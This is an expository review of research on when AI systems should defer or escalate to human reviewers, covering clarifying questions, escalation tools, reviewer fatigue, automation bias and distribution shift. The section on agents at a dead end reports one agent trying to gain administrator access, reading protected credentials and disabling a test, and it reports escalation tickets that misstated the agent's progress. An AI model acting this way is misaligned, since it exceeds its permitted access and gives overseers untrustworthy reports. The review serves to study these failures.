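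That 5% baseline may be too low for newer models, because the researchers set it using older ones, and stronger models may be able to infer some of the missing facts. Two-thirds of the tasks are also public, so developers could have trained on them. Some of the increase doesn't come from new models, since several old ones now score higher than they did in the paper. Opus 4.6 rose from 24% to 38.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 20% to 35.3%, while GPT-5.3-Codex stayed at about 4%. Even so, Fable 5.2 scores twice as high as Opus 4.6 on the same leaderboard.

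An agent's instructions can matter as much as its model. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding agents, which combine a model with its maker's instructions and tools. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 passed 7% of tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 passed 3%. Some of these products discourage or prevent the model from asking questions once it has started to write code.

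The researchers then added a question tool and detailed guidance on when and how to ask. Telling the agent that it must ask or fail the task raised Codex's average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7 and its pass rate to 53%. The same approach raised Claude Code's average by only 0.9 questions. Forbidding Claude Code to infer answers from existing code worked better, but its best pass rate was still only 15%.

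Much of Codex's original shortfall was therefore what Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. It asked too rarely, and an instruction to ask was enough to change that. But every task in the experiment required asking, so the results don't show how many needless questions the same instruction would produce when specifications are complete.

### Training a model to ask

Elfeki and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. They used reinforcement learning on 120 tasks of one kind and tested the result on 30 new tasks of each kind. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted an unresolved blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, it received up to 1 more point, in proportion to the share of blockers it had found.

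In a task with four blockers, finding a new one is therefore worth 0.55 points. Asking pays whenever the question has more than about a 15% chance of targeting one, since

$$0.55\,p-0.1\,(1-p)>0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>0.154$$

A developer who wanted fewer interruptions could raise the penalty for irrelevant questions.

According to a blog post on Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues' *HiL-Bench* (2026), training raised Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on SQL and 17 on software. Precision and recall both improved, and so did the pass rate, although the reward gave no points for solving the task. A model trained only on SQL also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller.

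Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty that it can't resolve by itself. The transfer between domains supports this, since rules about database columns would not help with software. But all the training tasks had several blockers, so the model may partly have learned to expect gaps and search for them. Testing it on tasks with no missing information could show whether it judges when asking is necessary or asks out of habit. There were also only 30 test tasks of each kind, so a single task changes the pass rate by more than 3 percentage points.

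### Carrying on at a dead end

Sometimes an agent needs a person to repair its working environment. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 102 solvable bug-fixing tasks and introduced faults, such as a source folder that the agent could read but not change. They tested eight models and limited each run to 80 steps. For each lasting fault, they specified what an agent must observe to have enough evidence of the problem. For the locked folder, the agent must have had an edit refused and must also have either seen who owns the folder or failed to change its permissions.

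When only outside help could fix the fault and agents had no escalation tool, they gathered sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs. On average, they had it after 7.5 steps and then made another 38.9 tool calls. Only a fifth of the runs ended within ten steps of the agent gathering the evidence, and 34.0% used all 80 steps. Chen and colleagues call this the *evidence–action gap*. The reasoning models that mentioned a missing fact and then answered anyway behaved similarly.

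Even without an escalation tool, the agents could have ended the run and marked their work as unverified. The measure is limited because it records what appeared in the agent's tool results, and an agent may have had all the evidence without concluding that it was stuck.

Carrying on also led to unsafe behaviour. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash tried to gain administrator access and read protected credentials, and it disabled a test. Without the escalation tool, 18.0% of its runs with such faults included at least one unsafe request. For all eight models, every unsafe request the researchers detected in these runs came after the agent had sufficient evidence.

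### What an escalation tool changed

Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for handing the task to a person and told them to use it for lasting faults they couldn't fix. The tool ended the run and filed a ticket describing the problem. The table compares runs with and without the tool for faults that needed outside help.

| After sufficient evidence | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
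| Further tool calls, on average | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs ending within ten steps | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs using all 80 steps | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request | 3.9% | 0.7% |

The agents acted on the evidence sooner than before, though they diagnosed the faults no faster. The effect varied greatly between models. The share of runs that reached the step limit fell by 73 percentage points for Kimi K2.5. Qwen3-Coder 30B filed a ticket in only 19.7% of runs and otherwise tended to submit unverified work, as it had without the tool.

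The tool also led some agents to give up on faults that would have cleared without intervention. In one type of temporary fault, the environment failed twice and then recovered. Ten runs on this type ended in a handoff with no code saved, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra's successful repairs across all temporary faults fell from 143 of 204 runs (70.1%) to 130 (63.7%). The nine needless handoffs can explain at most nine of the 13 lost repairs. Terra's drop was not statistically significant, and the success rate across all eight models fell by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

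Terra also had less to gain than most because it had never reached the step limit without the tool. The benefit was mainly fewer wasted calls and clearer reports. For Kimi K2.5, the tool prevented most of the runs that would have continued to the limit, and success on temporary faults didn't change. So whether the tool is worthwhile depends on the model and on how often faults are temporary.

After a model escalates, the task gets finished only if someone fixes the problem. In an experiment on 102 other tasks, a script repaired the environment after Qwen3-Coder 30B escalated and let the model continue. The researchers also tested a monitor that watched for signs of a lasting fault and reminded the model to review what it could still do. With it, escalations rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of runs with lasting faults, and completed repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

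With or without the monitor, the model solved about half of the tasks when there was no fault. If we take that rate as the ideal and assume the model could solve none of the blocked tasks without help, the monitor raised the share of the ideal benefit that the model realized from about 15% to about 44%. The remaining loss comes largely from blocked runs in which the model still didn't escalate.

The person who receives a ticket also needs to know what the agent has already done. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rate 3,149 tickets from the eight models without being told which model wrote each, and it rated 74.1% as having enough information to act on. Almost all described the fault and the help required, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress, such as which changes it had saved or tested. Kimi K2.5 filed a ticket in 82.0% of runs with lasting faults, but only 52.7%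 of its tickets were rated sufficient. Terra's own tickets were rated sufficient most often, at 92.1%, which may partly reflect a preference for its own style.

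## What happens to the benefit when reviewers make mistakes?

Deferral helps only to the extent that the reviewer is more accurate than the AI on the deferred cases, so a modest drop in the reviewer's accuracy can remove much of the benefit. In the 1,000-case example, the reviewer is right on 75% of the 200 deferred cases, where the AI would have been right on 55%, so deferral gains 40 right answers. If the reviewer were right on 65%, deferral would gain only 20, half as many. At 55% it would gain none, and below that it would lead to fewer right answers than the AI would get alone.

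Mistakes made at a steady rate are the easiest to allow for, because a rejector trained on the reviewer's past answers can learn to defer less to a weak reviewer. Deferring to a weak reviewer can still help in some cases. Gupta (2019), an early version of the delegation experiments by Fügener and colleagues, reports that the AI's results improved even when it handed cases to low-performing people.

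Two other problems are harder. A reviewer's accuracy can change during the day while the deferral rule stays the same. Deferral can also change how reviewers work, so that their accuracy before the system was introduced no longer predicts their accuracy with it.

### How accuracy drifts

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The paper also cites a study that compared 117,402 preliminary reports by trainee radiologists with the final versions after a senior colleague's review. The similarity between the two versions fell over the working day, with a partial recovery around midday that was smaller towards the end of the week.

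Large drift is less common in short, simple tasks. Mou and colleagues looked at 2,571 crowd workers who had each labelled 200 small photographs. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half of the session to the second for only 18 of them, and nine of those had passed the checks meant to catch inattentive workers.

If the reviewer's accuracy depends on the time $t$, so does the best rule. The system should defer when

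$$P_t(m_t=y\mid x)\;\geq\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$$

This is the earlier rule, except that the reviewer's accuracy now depends on the time of day. Suppose a model is 80% confident about each of 1,000 scans, half of which arrive in the morning. A radiologist is right on 90% of such scans in the morning and 70% in the afternoon. A rule based only on the radiologist's 80% average can't distinguish between the model and the radiologist, and the team makes 200 errors whichever it picks. Deferring to the radiologist in the morning and using the model in the afternoon reduces the total to 150.

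Knowing the time of day helps only because the radiologist's accuracy starts above the model's and later falls below it. If the radiologist's accuracy had fallen from 95% to 85%, tiredness would still have caused errors, but the best rule would have been to defer every scan to the radiologist all day.

### A rule that follows the reviewer

Mou and colleagues compared three systems, all trained with versions of the standard softmax loss. One had a fixed rule that ignored time. Another had a separate "defer" output for each position in the sequence of cases, so it could learn that the reviewer tends to do badly on, say, the 40th case. The third calculated its "defer" score with a *recurrent network*, which carries forward a summary of earlier steps. At each step, this network received the features of the current case and a record of whether the reviewer's last known answer was right.

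That record covered every case in training, but it can't in use because nobody asks the reviewer about the cases the system keeps. The tests therefore updated the record only after a deferral and otherwise kept the last known outcome.

For the CIFAR-10 photographs, simulated reviewers followed the accuracy curves of three real crowd workers. Annotator 454 was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Annotator 1004's accuracy dropped to about 15% for a short stretch and then recovered. Annotator 54's accuracy changed more gradually. The table gives team accuracy, averaged over sequences of 50 images.

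| Deferral rule | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Separate output for each position | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Recurrent | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent, no feedback on the reviewer | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

With annotator 454, adapting to the time removed more than a third of the team's errors. Nearly all of the improvement came from the schedule the systems had learned in training. Feedback on the reviewer's answers added at most 0.4 points, because a reviewer who always tires at the same point is predictable from the time alone.

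Feedback matters more when the reviewer departs from the schedule, but it doesn't fully compensate. The researchers lowered the reviewer's accuracy by 15 points for five images without warning. During the dip, the recurrent system's lead over the fixed rule shrank from 2.2 points to 0.7 for annotator 1004, and from 0.9 to 0.2 for annotator 54. In another test, the sequence ran ten images past the training length. When annotator 54 was also 10 points less accurate than before, the recurrent system did 1.6 points worse than the fixed rule. A system that has stopped deferring also can't detect that the reviewer has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check.

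They also replaced the simulated answers with the annotators' real ones. The recurrent system beat the fixed rule by 3.8 points for annotator 454 (95% interval 1.7 to 6.0), 1.8 for annotator 1004 (0.5 to 3.3) and 0.8 for annotator 54 (−0.3 to 1.9). This replay shows that the gain survives when some images are harder for people than others. But the accuracy curves used in training came from these same 200 answers per person, so the replay doesn't show that a schedule learned from one session would fit the same person's next session.

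### How much drift it takes

The chest X-ray experiment, on the CheXpert dataset, better shows when tracking is worthwhile. Mou and colleagues took the weekly pattern from the study of trainee reports and scaled it so that the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from 69.5% to 88.5%. This 19-point swing was too small to change the deferral decisions, so they amplified it until accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%, which they describe as a stress test rather than an estimate of real performance. With the amplified drift, adapting deferral to the time raised the team's AUROC from 0.792 to 0.837, averaged over 14 findings. With a similar pattern from an emergency department, AUROC rose from 0.774 to 0.807.

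The method can clearly follow large swings. But if 19 points made no difference, an adaptive rule may improve little on a fixed one when radiologists are ordinarily tired, even though that tiredness harms patients somewhat.

A test on hate speech allows a rough estimate of the share of the ideal benefit realized. A simulated reviewer's accuracy fell steadily from 100% to 55% over ten tweets, while the classifier alone was right on about 88%. Since the reviewer's errors did not depend on the tweet's content, the hindsight oracle would have been right on about 97%. The fixed rule reached 90.7% and the recurrent one 92.1%, or roughly 30% and 45% of the oracle's gain over the classifier alone.

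### When each deferral adds to the fatigue

In these experiments the reviewer tires over time, regardless of what the system does. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, assume instead that only deferred cases tire the reviewer. Each deferral then makes the reviewer slightly worse at the next one, so the deferral rule has to account for the effect on later cases.

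Suppose a reviewer is right on 95% of the first 50 cases they review in a day and on 70% after that. The model is 90% likely to be right on each of the 50 cases that arrive in the morning, and 60% likely on each of the 50 that arrive in the afternoon. A rule that considers one case at a time defers all 100, since the reviewer is always more likely to be right than the model. Compared with the model alone, this gains an average of 2.5 right answers in the morning and 5 in the afternoon. A rule that defers only the afternoon cases gains 17.5 with half as many reviews, because the reviewer is still 95% accurate when those cases arrive.

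Zhang and colleagues train such a rule by reinforcement learning. It receives the current case and the number of cases the reviewer has handled so far, earns a point for each right answer, and has to keep the share of deferrals within set limits. After a short warm-up, the simulated reviewer's accuracy follows

$$w(\rho)=w_{\text{base}}+\frac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{k(\rho-\rho_0)}}$$

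where $\rho$ is the number of cases reviewed, $\rho_0$ the point at which the decline is half complete, and $k$ its steepness. On four image datasets, this rule was more accurate than four earlier methods at every level of coverage.

The simulated fatigue is severe, however. With values in the middle of the ranges used for CIFAR-100, the reviewer's accuracy falls from 86% after 45 reviews to 49% after 105. The classifier's accuracy is 65%, so the reviewer goes from much better than the AI to much worse within one session, which is when looking ahead helps most. The fatigue model also leaves out recovery during a session, so it can't be used to determine when a break would help more than a better rule.

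### Learning about reviewers during use

The systems that Mou and colleagues tested train on sequences in which the reviewer answers every case, and Zhang and colleagues' system needs simulated reviewers for training. The algorithm in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) needs neither. It starts with no information about the reviewers, who may come and go, and learns from each decision. Its only feedback is whether the answer it used was right, so when it answers a case itself, it learns nothing about how a reviewer would have done.

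It therefore has to experiment. On case number $t$, it chooses at random among all the possible answers and available reviewers with probability

$$\gamma_t=\min\{1/2,\;t^{-1/3}\}$$

and otherwise takes the option with the highest score. That is one case in ten by the thousandth case and one in a hundred by the millionth. Over the first thousand cases it adds up to about 150 random choices. Random deferrals mainly cost reviewers' time, but some of these choices are random answers, which a hospital could hardly accept.

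In return, the algorithm's total excess loss over $T$ cases, compared with the best single rule in hindsight, is guaranteed to grow no faster than $T^{2/3}$ under certain conditions on the model and the loss. The limit on the average excess per case shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many cases. The best single rule can adjust as a reviewer tires only if its inputs include the time of day or something like it.

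Dang and colleagues tested a variant on 100,000 news articles in four categories, with three simulated reviewers. At first, each reviewer was always right on two categories and guessed on the other two, and these strengths moved to different categories during the run. The algorithm kept choosing reviewers selectively, the ones it consulted were usually right, and the team's accuracy rose. This approach suits a changing pool of reviewers with no records. If the same person tires in the same way each day and past answers exist, Mou and colleagues' systems can use that pattern from the first case onward.

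### What reviewers know about the deferral

Most estimates of a team's accuracy combine the AI's answers with answers people gave when no AI was involved. These estimates are right only if people work the same way on cases they know an AI has passed to them.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this with 198 people who looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The AI had deferred every photograph, and the researchers chose them so that its own prediction was right on exactly half. They varied only the message beside the photograph. The last two figures below are calculated from the averages they report.

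| Message | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the AI | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

The AI's accuracy on these photographs was 50%, so deferral raised accuracy by about 6.5 points with the worst message and 11.9 with the best, nearly twice as much. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people who knew the AI had deferred expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder. Seeing the prediction alone lowered accuracy by 8.7 points on photographs the AI got wrong and raised it by only 5.1 on those it got right.

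They warned that the pattern might not hold for other tasks, and it did not hold among clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) had 259 clinicians choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, who may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. An AI gave a score for each condition. For one group of clinicians, it withheld its wrong predictions, along with a few right ones, and displayed a message saying that it deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the decisions on which the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld.

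| | No AI | AI's prediction shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments (false positive rate) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments (false negative rate) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Deferral prevented the unnecessary treatments that bad advice had caused, but clinicians missed more treatments than without AI. They may have taken the lack of AI output about a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it, although they had ticked a box to confirm that they understood otherwise. Or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. Among clinicians who had used such tools before, the rate of missed treatments was only 2 points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among the others, though the study was too small to test that difference.

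Haste or tiredness could also have raised the number of missed treatments in the later cases, because every clinician did the three cases without AI first. There was almost no difference in missed treatments between the second and third columns, which is the comparison the researchers randomized.

The fall in right decisions from 62% to 55% wasn't statistically significant either. If it is real, its importance depends on how well the AI chooses what to defer. The AI was right on only about 11% of the predictions it withheld, so deferring them still gained 44 points instead of the expected 51. If the AI had been right on half of them, deferral would have gained 5 points instead of 12.

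*Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) reports a more encouraging result. In an experiment with 196 participants, people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI delegated cases to them, whether or not they knew about the delegation. Hemmer and colleagues attribute both effects to participants' greater confidence in their own ability. Some of that confidence may have been justified, since an AI that passes on the cases people are good at gives them more chances to succeed.

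### Streams of hard or rare cases

Even if reviewers don't change how they work, their record on ordinary cases will overstate how well they do on deferred ones. Individual volunteers had been right on 96.1% of the photographs that Bondi and colleagues used to tune their deferral rule, but the participants in the experiment were right on only about 60% of the deferred photographs. The two groups were different people and the sample was deliberately balanced, but much of the difference must come from the photographs, because animals that are far away or half hidden are hard for everyone.

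Worse, people and the AI found the same photographs hard. Participants who didn't see the AI's prediction were right on 66.3% of the photographs the AI got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than chance. On a larger set of about 150,000 photographs, the AI deferred 1,297 and would have been right on 57.7% of them. If reviewers did as well on these as in the experiment, they would be right on about 60%, or about 25 more photographs than the AI. A perfect reviewer would be right on about 550 more than the AI, so deferral would realize around 5% of the ideal benefit.

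Reviewing only hard cases might also lower accuracy by tiring people faster, since they no longer have easy cases to give them a rest. Jabbour and colleagues didn't measure fatigue, but they found that clinicians rated cases as slightly more difficult when the AI deferred than when the clinicians worked without it.

Deferral can also change how common a condition is among the cases a reviewer sees. Suppose a shadow on a scan is 20 times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one. If one patient in 100 is sick, the shadow means a 17% chance of disease. If the AI clears most healthy patients and one in five of the remaining patients is sick, the same shadow means an 83% chance. A reviewer who still works by the old odds will miss disease. If the system instead sends reviewers mostly false alarms, they learn to expect nothing and need stronger evidence to be convinced by a rare positive.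 Neither Bondi and colleagues nor Jabbour and colleagues varied how rare the positives were, so their results give no estimate of this effect.

### The price of attention

Reviewers also need a reason to look carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that keeping people vigilant becomes more expensive as AI becomes more reliable, according to a summary in Knowledge at Wharton.

A simple version, with invented numbers, has a reviewer check an AI's answers. A careful check costs the reviewer €1 worth of effort and always catches an error. The employer can see only whether the final answer was right, so it pays a bonus of $b$ euros for each right answer. If the AI is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, a reviewer who approves everything unread still earns the bonus most of the time. Checking pays only if

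$$b-1\;\geq\;(1-\varepsilon)\,b\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad b\geq\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

The bonus has to be €10 per case if the AI is wrong 10% of the time and €100 if it is wrong 1% of the time, even though checking then prevents only a tenth as many errors. Bastani and Cachon conclude that an organization may rationally choose to do without the reviewer, delay the better AI, or even prefer a less reliable one.

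Good deferral reduces this problem by concentrating the AI's errors in the cases it defers. If the AI is wrong on 40% of those cases, a bonus of €2.50 is enough, and the reviewer has far fewer cases to check. Bastani and Cachon similarly favour AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. The advantage disappears if the system defers so cautiously that its suggested answers on deferred cases are nearly always right.

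The evidence that people do become less careful comes from cases where AI advises them rather than defers to them. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute describes a paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who calls the effect "falling asleep at the wheel". Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job applications. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's account that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

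### Limits on reviewers' time

Most deferral methods choose the best decision-maker for each case separately, which goes wrong when that person has limited time. Leitão gives the example of fraud detection, where analysts might review 5% of purchases. If one analyst is better than the rest of the team at everything, a standard system would send that analyst every case. The analyst should instead receive only the cases the others are most likely to get wrong.

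The table gives invented accuracies for two analysts and a model on 200 doubtful purchases a day.

| Purchases | Number | Model | Senior analyst | Junior analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately hard | 100 | 80% | 96% | 94% |
| Very hard | 100 | 60% | 90% | 64% |

With unlimited time, the senior analyst would decide everything and get 186 right. Suppose instead that each analyst can review only 100 purchases a day. If the system sends each purchase to the best analyst still available, and the two kinds arrive evenly mixed, the senior analyst reaches that limit at midday and the team gets 172 right. If the senior analyst takes only the very hard purchases and the junior analyst takes the others, the team gets 184 right. This split works better because the senior analyst's lead over the junior analyst is 26 points on the very hard purchases and only 2 points on the others.

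A tighter limit also changes which purchases the system should defer. If each analyst can review only 50, deferring the 100 on which the model is least confident gives 157 right answers. The system gets 162 right if the model keeps half of the very hard purchases and the junior analyst reviews 50 moderately hard ones instead. This is because the junior analyst is hardly better than the model on the very hard purchases but much better on the moderately hard ones.

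A system can make such choices one case at a time by putting a price on each reviewer's time. If $p_{ij}$ is the chance that decision-maker $j$ is right on case $i$, and $\lambda_j$ is the price of that person's time (zero for the model), the case should go to whoever has the highest

$$p_{ij}-\lambda_j$$

When each analyst can do at most 100 reviews, any penalty between 2 and 26 points for sending a case to the senior analyst, with no penalty for the junior one, produces the best assignment. The right penalty depends on how many cases of each kind will arrive, so one that works on a normal day will be too low when requests surge.

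Estimating $p_{ij}$ takes a lot of analysts' time. Leitão points out that if every analyst in a team of ten reviewed every deferred purchase to provide training data, the team could handle only a tenth as many purchases. A service's existing records are a poor substitute, because analysts saw only the purchases an earlier rule had sent them.

Joint training adds a further risk when analysts run out of time. It lets the classifier skip learning the cases it is likely to defer, which is harmless as long as analysts can take them. If the analysts are suddenly unavailable, the classifier has to decide purchases it never learned to judge.

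## What happens when the cases change after training?

Developers choose a deferral threshold using past cases, so it may stop working when new cases differ. The model may make more errors, and its confidence scores may no longer be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. With the same threshold, it may also defer too many or too few cases. If one event affects many cases at once, reviewers may get more requests than they can handle.

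In the 1,000-case example, the system defers 200 cases and catches 90 of the AI's 150 errors, or 60%. Suppose the hospital then buys a new scanner but keeps the same threshold. The AI now makes 250 errors per 1,000 cases and is overconfident about images from the new machine. The system defers only 100 cases and catches 50 errors, or 20%. The error rate on the cases it keeps rises from 7.5% to 22.2%.

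The table adds the causes one at a time. In the second row, the AI makes more errors, but the system still defers 60% of the AI's wrong answers and 13% of its right ones. In the third row, the system drops deferrals at random until 100 are left.

| Situation | Deferred | Errors caught | Errors missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 200 | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| More errors | 247 | 150 | 100 | 60% |
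| More errors, too few deferrals | 100 | 61 | 189 | 24% |
| More errors, too few deferrals, worse ranking | 100 | 50 | 200 | 20% |

If only the number of errors had risen, the share would have stayed at 60% and reviewers would have received 47 more cases. Most of the fall in the share comes from deferring too few cases. A real threshold would drop the least suspicious deferrals first, so the table understates the loss from worse ranking. Reviewers would see their workload halve, which could easily look like an improvement.

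Training on the reviewer's answers doesn't prevent this. In the melanoma example, suppose a new camera lowers the model's accuracy on strongly pigmented lesions from 97% to 90%, while its confidence stays at 97%. The doctor is right on 95% of these lesions and should now decide them, but the rejector still leaves them to the model. The model alone now makes 135 errors, the old rule makes 115, and the best achievable rule would make 80. The old rule therefore avoids 20 of the 55 errors that the best achievable rule would avoid, so it realizes 36% of the achievable gain, down from 100% before the change.

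A change in the mix of cases can do less harm. If the clinic sees three times as many lesions without pigment, the team makes more errors. But the best rule is still to defer faintly pigmented lesions, because neither the AI's nor the humans' accuracy on any group has changed.

### Corrupted photographs and a new hospital

Rabanser and Papernot tested how shift affects the selective classification gap between a classifier and the error oracle. They first sheared, rotated and moved the two-moons points. Then they used CIFAR-10C, which adds corruptions such as blur and noise to the CIFAR-10 test photographs at five severity levels. For a natural shift, they used Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital system than its training images.

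The gap widened as the corruption became more severe, and also at the new hospital. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that abstention no longer isolated the easy cases and that the classifiers became confidently wrong.

A wider gap doesn't prove that the scores rank errors less well. Even with random scores, the average gap usually grows when accuracy falls. The comparison also uses equal coverage for the real classifier and the oracle on the new data, so it leaves out any damage that occurs if a service keeps its old threshold and ends up at a different coverage. In the scanner example, the system misses more than three times as many errors as before, yet the gap at its actual coverage shrinks from 7.5 points to 5.6 because an oracle that keeps 900 cases also has to keep many errors.

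Rabanser and Papernot also give an upper limit on the part of the gap that shift adds:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}\le\sup_{f\in\mathcal{H}}\big|\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{train}}}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{test}}}[f]\big|$$

The right-hand side is the largest difference between the old and new averages of any function $f$ in a chosen class $\mathcal{H}$. The paper concludes from this that larger shifts lead to wider gaps, but the right-hand side is only an upper limit, so a larger shift allows a wider gap without guaranteeing one. A large shift towards easy cases could narrow the gap.

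Medical results differ accordingly. Deferral still improved on the average radiologist at two new mammography sites, but InternVL2.5-8B failed on glioma patients' brain scans.

### Why guarantees fail

Some developers attach a guarantee to the threshold. In the 1,000-case example, the error rate on the kept cases was 7.5% with a margin of 1.8 points, so a developer might promise that it is below about 9.3%. With the new scanner, the error rate is 22.2%. The margin accounts for chance in which old cases the developer tested, but not for a change in the cases themselves. Testing a hundred times as many old cases would lower the promised limit to about 7.7%, even further from the actual rate.

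*Conformal prediction* is a popular way to get guarantees without assuming anything about the model. For each of $n$ past cases, the developer computes a score that is high if the model gave the right answer a low probability. The cutoff is the score in position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the lowest. For a new case, the system lists every answer whose score is at most the cutoff. The list contains the right answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A system can decide the cases that have exactly one answer on the list and defer the others.

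The proof requires the old and new cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores. With 99 past cases and $\alpha=10\%$, the cutoff is the 90th lowest past score, and the new score has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90 of the 100 scores.

If a new scanner makes the model worse, high scores become more common and the new score is no longer equally likely to take each rank. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of old and new cases. What remains of the guarantee is

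$$P(\text{right answer on the list})\;\ge\;1-\alpha-d_{TV}(P,Q)$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any event. If that difference is 15 points, a 90% guarantee becomes a 75% one. A hospital would rarely know the difference in advance.

Even without a shift, the guarantee limits the failure rate over all cases, and the rate among the cases the system keeps can be higher. If the system keeps 80% of cases and every wrong list is among them, a 10% overall failure rate means 12.5% of the kept answers are wrong. Workload guarantees also depend on exchangeability. After a shift, a threshold that deferred 20% of the old cases might defer 10% or 50% of the new ones.

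If only the mix of cases has changed, a developer can restore the guarantee by weighting each past case by how much more common its type has become. In the clinic with three times as many lesions without pigment, each past lesion of that type would count three times. Rabanser and Papernot recommend this method, *importance weighting*, for dealing with shift. It can't help with a type of case missing from the past data, because there is nothing to weight. It also can't help if the new camera makes the model less accurate on lesions that look the same to the system as before.

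### Agents on unfamiliar tasks

For an agent, one mistake on an unfamiliar task can lead to even less familiar situations. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) built the YRC-Bench ("yield and request control") benchmark to test when such an agent should get help. An agent called the novice trains on one set of tasks until it does them well, then faces harder or different ones with an expert available to take over. At each step, a *coordination policy* decides whether the novice or the expert acts. The developer has to choose this policy without access to the expert or the new tasks.

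The benchmark covers 19 environments: three grid mazes, 11 video games and five tasks for a robot arm. If $R_t$ is the ordinary reward at step $t$ and $\bar R$ the expert's average reward per step, the policy earns

$$r_t=R_t-\alpha\,\bar R\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{the expert acts at step }t]$$

Using the expert carries no penalty at $\alpha=0$, while a policy that always used the expert would get about zero reward at $\alpha=1$. Danesh and colleagues combine the results for several values of $\alpha$ into one score.

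Their oracle is a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the new tasks, with the expert present. It has to choose without knowing how each step will turn out, so it is closer to the best achievable rule than to the hindsight oracle. Training may not have found the best policy, in which case the true ideal is higher.

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies. Some methods asked for help when the novice's confidence fell below a threshold, and others when a detector classed the situation as new. No method performed best in more than three environments, and the best methods often fell well short of the oracle. Asking for help at random, with a probability chosen in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

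One possible reason is that an agent can be stuck but confident, in which case an agent using a threshold policy would never ask for help. An agent that asks at random on 10% of steps has an 88% chance of getting help within 20 steps.

To find out what held the methods back, the researchers looked separately at how a method generates candidate policies and how it picks one. Picking is hard without the new tasks, so they simulated the situation on the old ones. The ordinary novice stood in for the expert, and a weaker novice, trained on only a few tasks, stood in for the ordinary novice. This worked well in most environments, where picking policies by their true performance on the new tasks instead brought little improvement. But the researchers had left out environments where they couldn't build a suitable weak novice, and had noticed that the simulation did badly in many of those.

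Better candidates helped much more. When the researchers used the oracle's candidates but still picked among them by simulation, performance rose substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. They conclude that thresholds and novelty detectors are too simple a class of policy. That may be true, but the oracle's candidates were neural networks, which can represent more complex rules, and they had also trained on the new tasks with the expert. The experiment doesn't show how much a richer class of policy would gain without that training.

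The oracle also did better in 15 environments when it could see the raw situation in addition to the novice's internal features or action probabilities. This suggests that an agent trained only to perform tasks may not develop a usable signal of when it needs help.

All the experts were programs, either trained on the new tasks or written specifically for them. They were always available, and the penalty for using them was the same at every step, so the benchmark can't show what happens when many agents need help at once.

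### When every car asks at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion.

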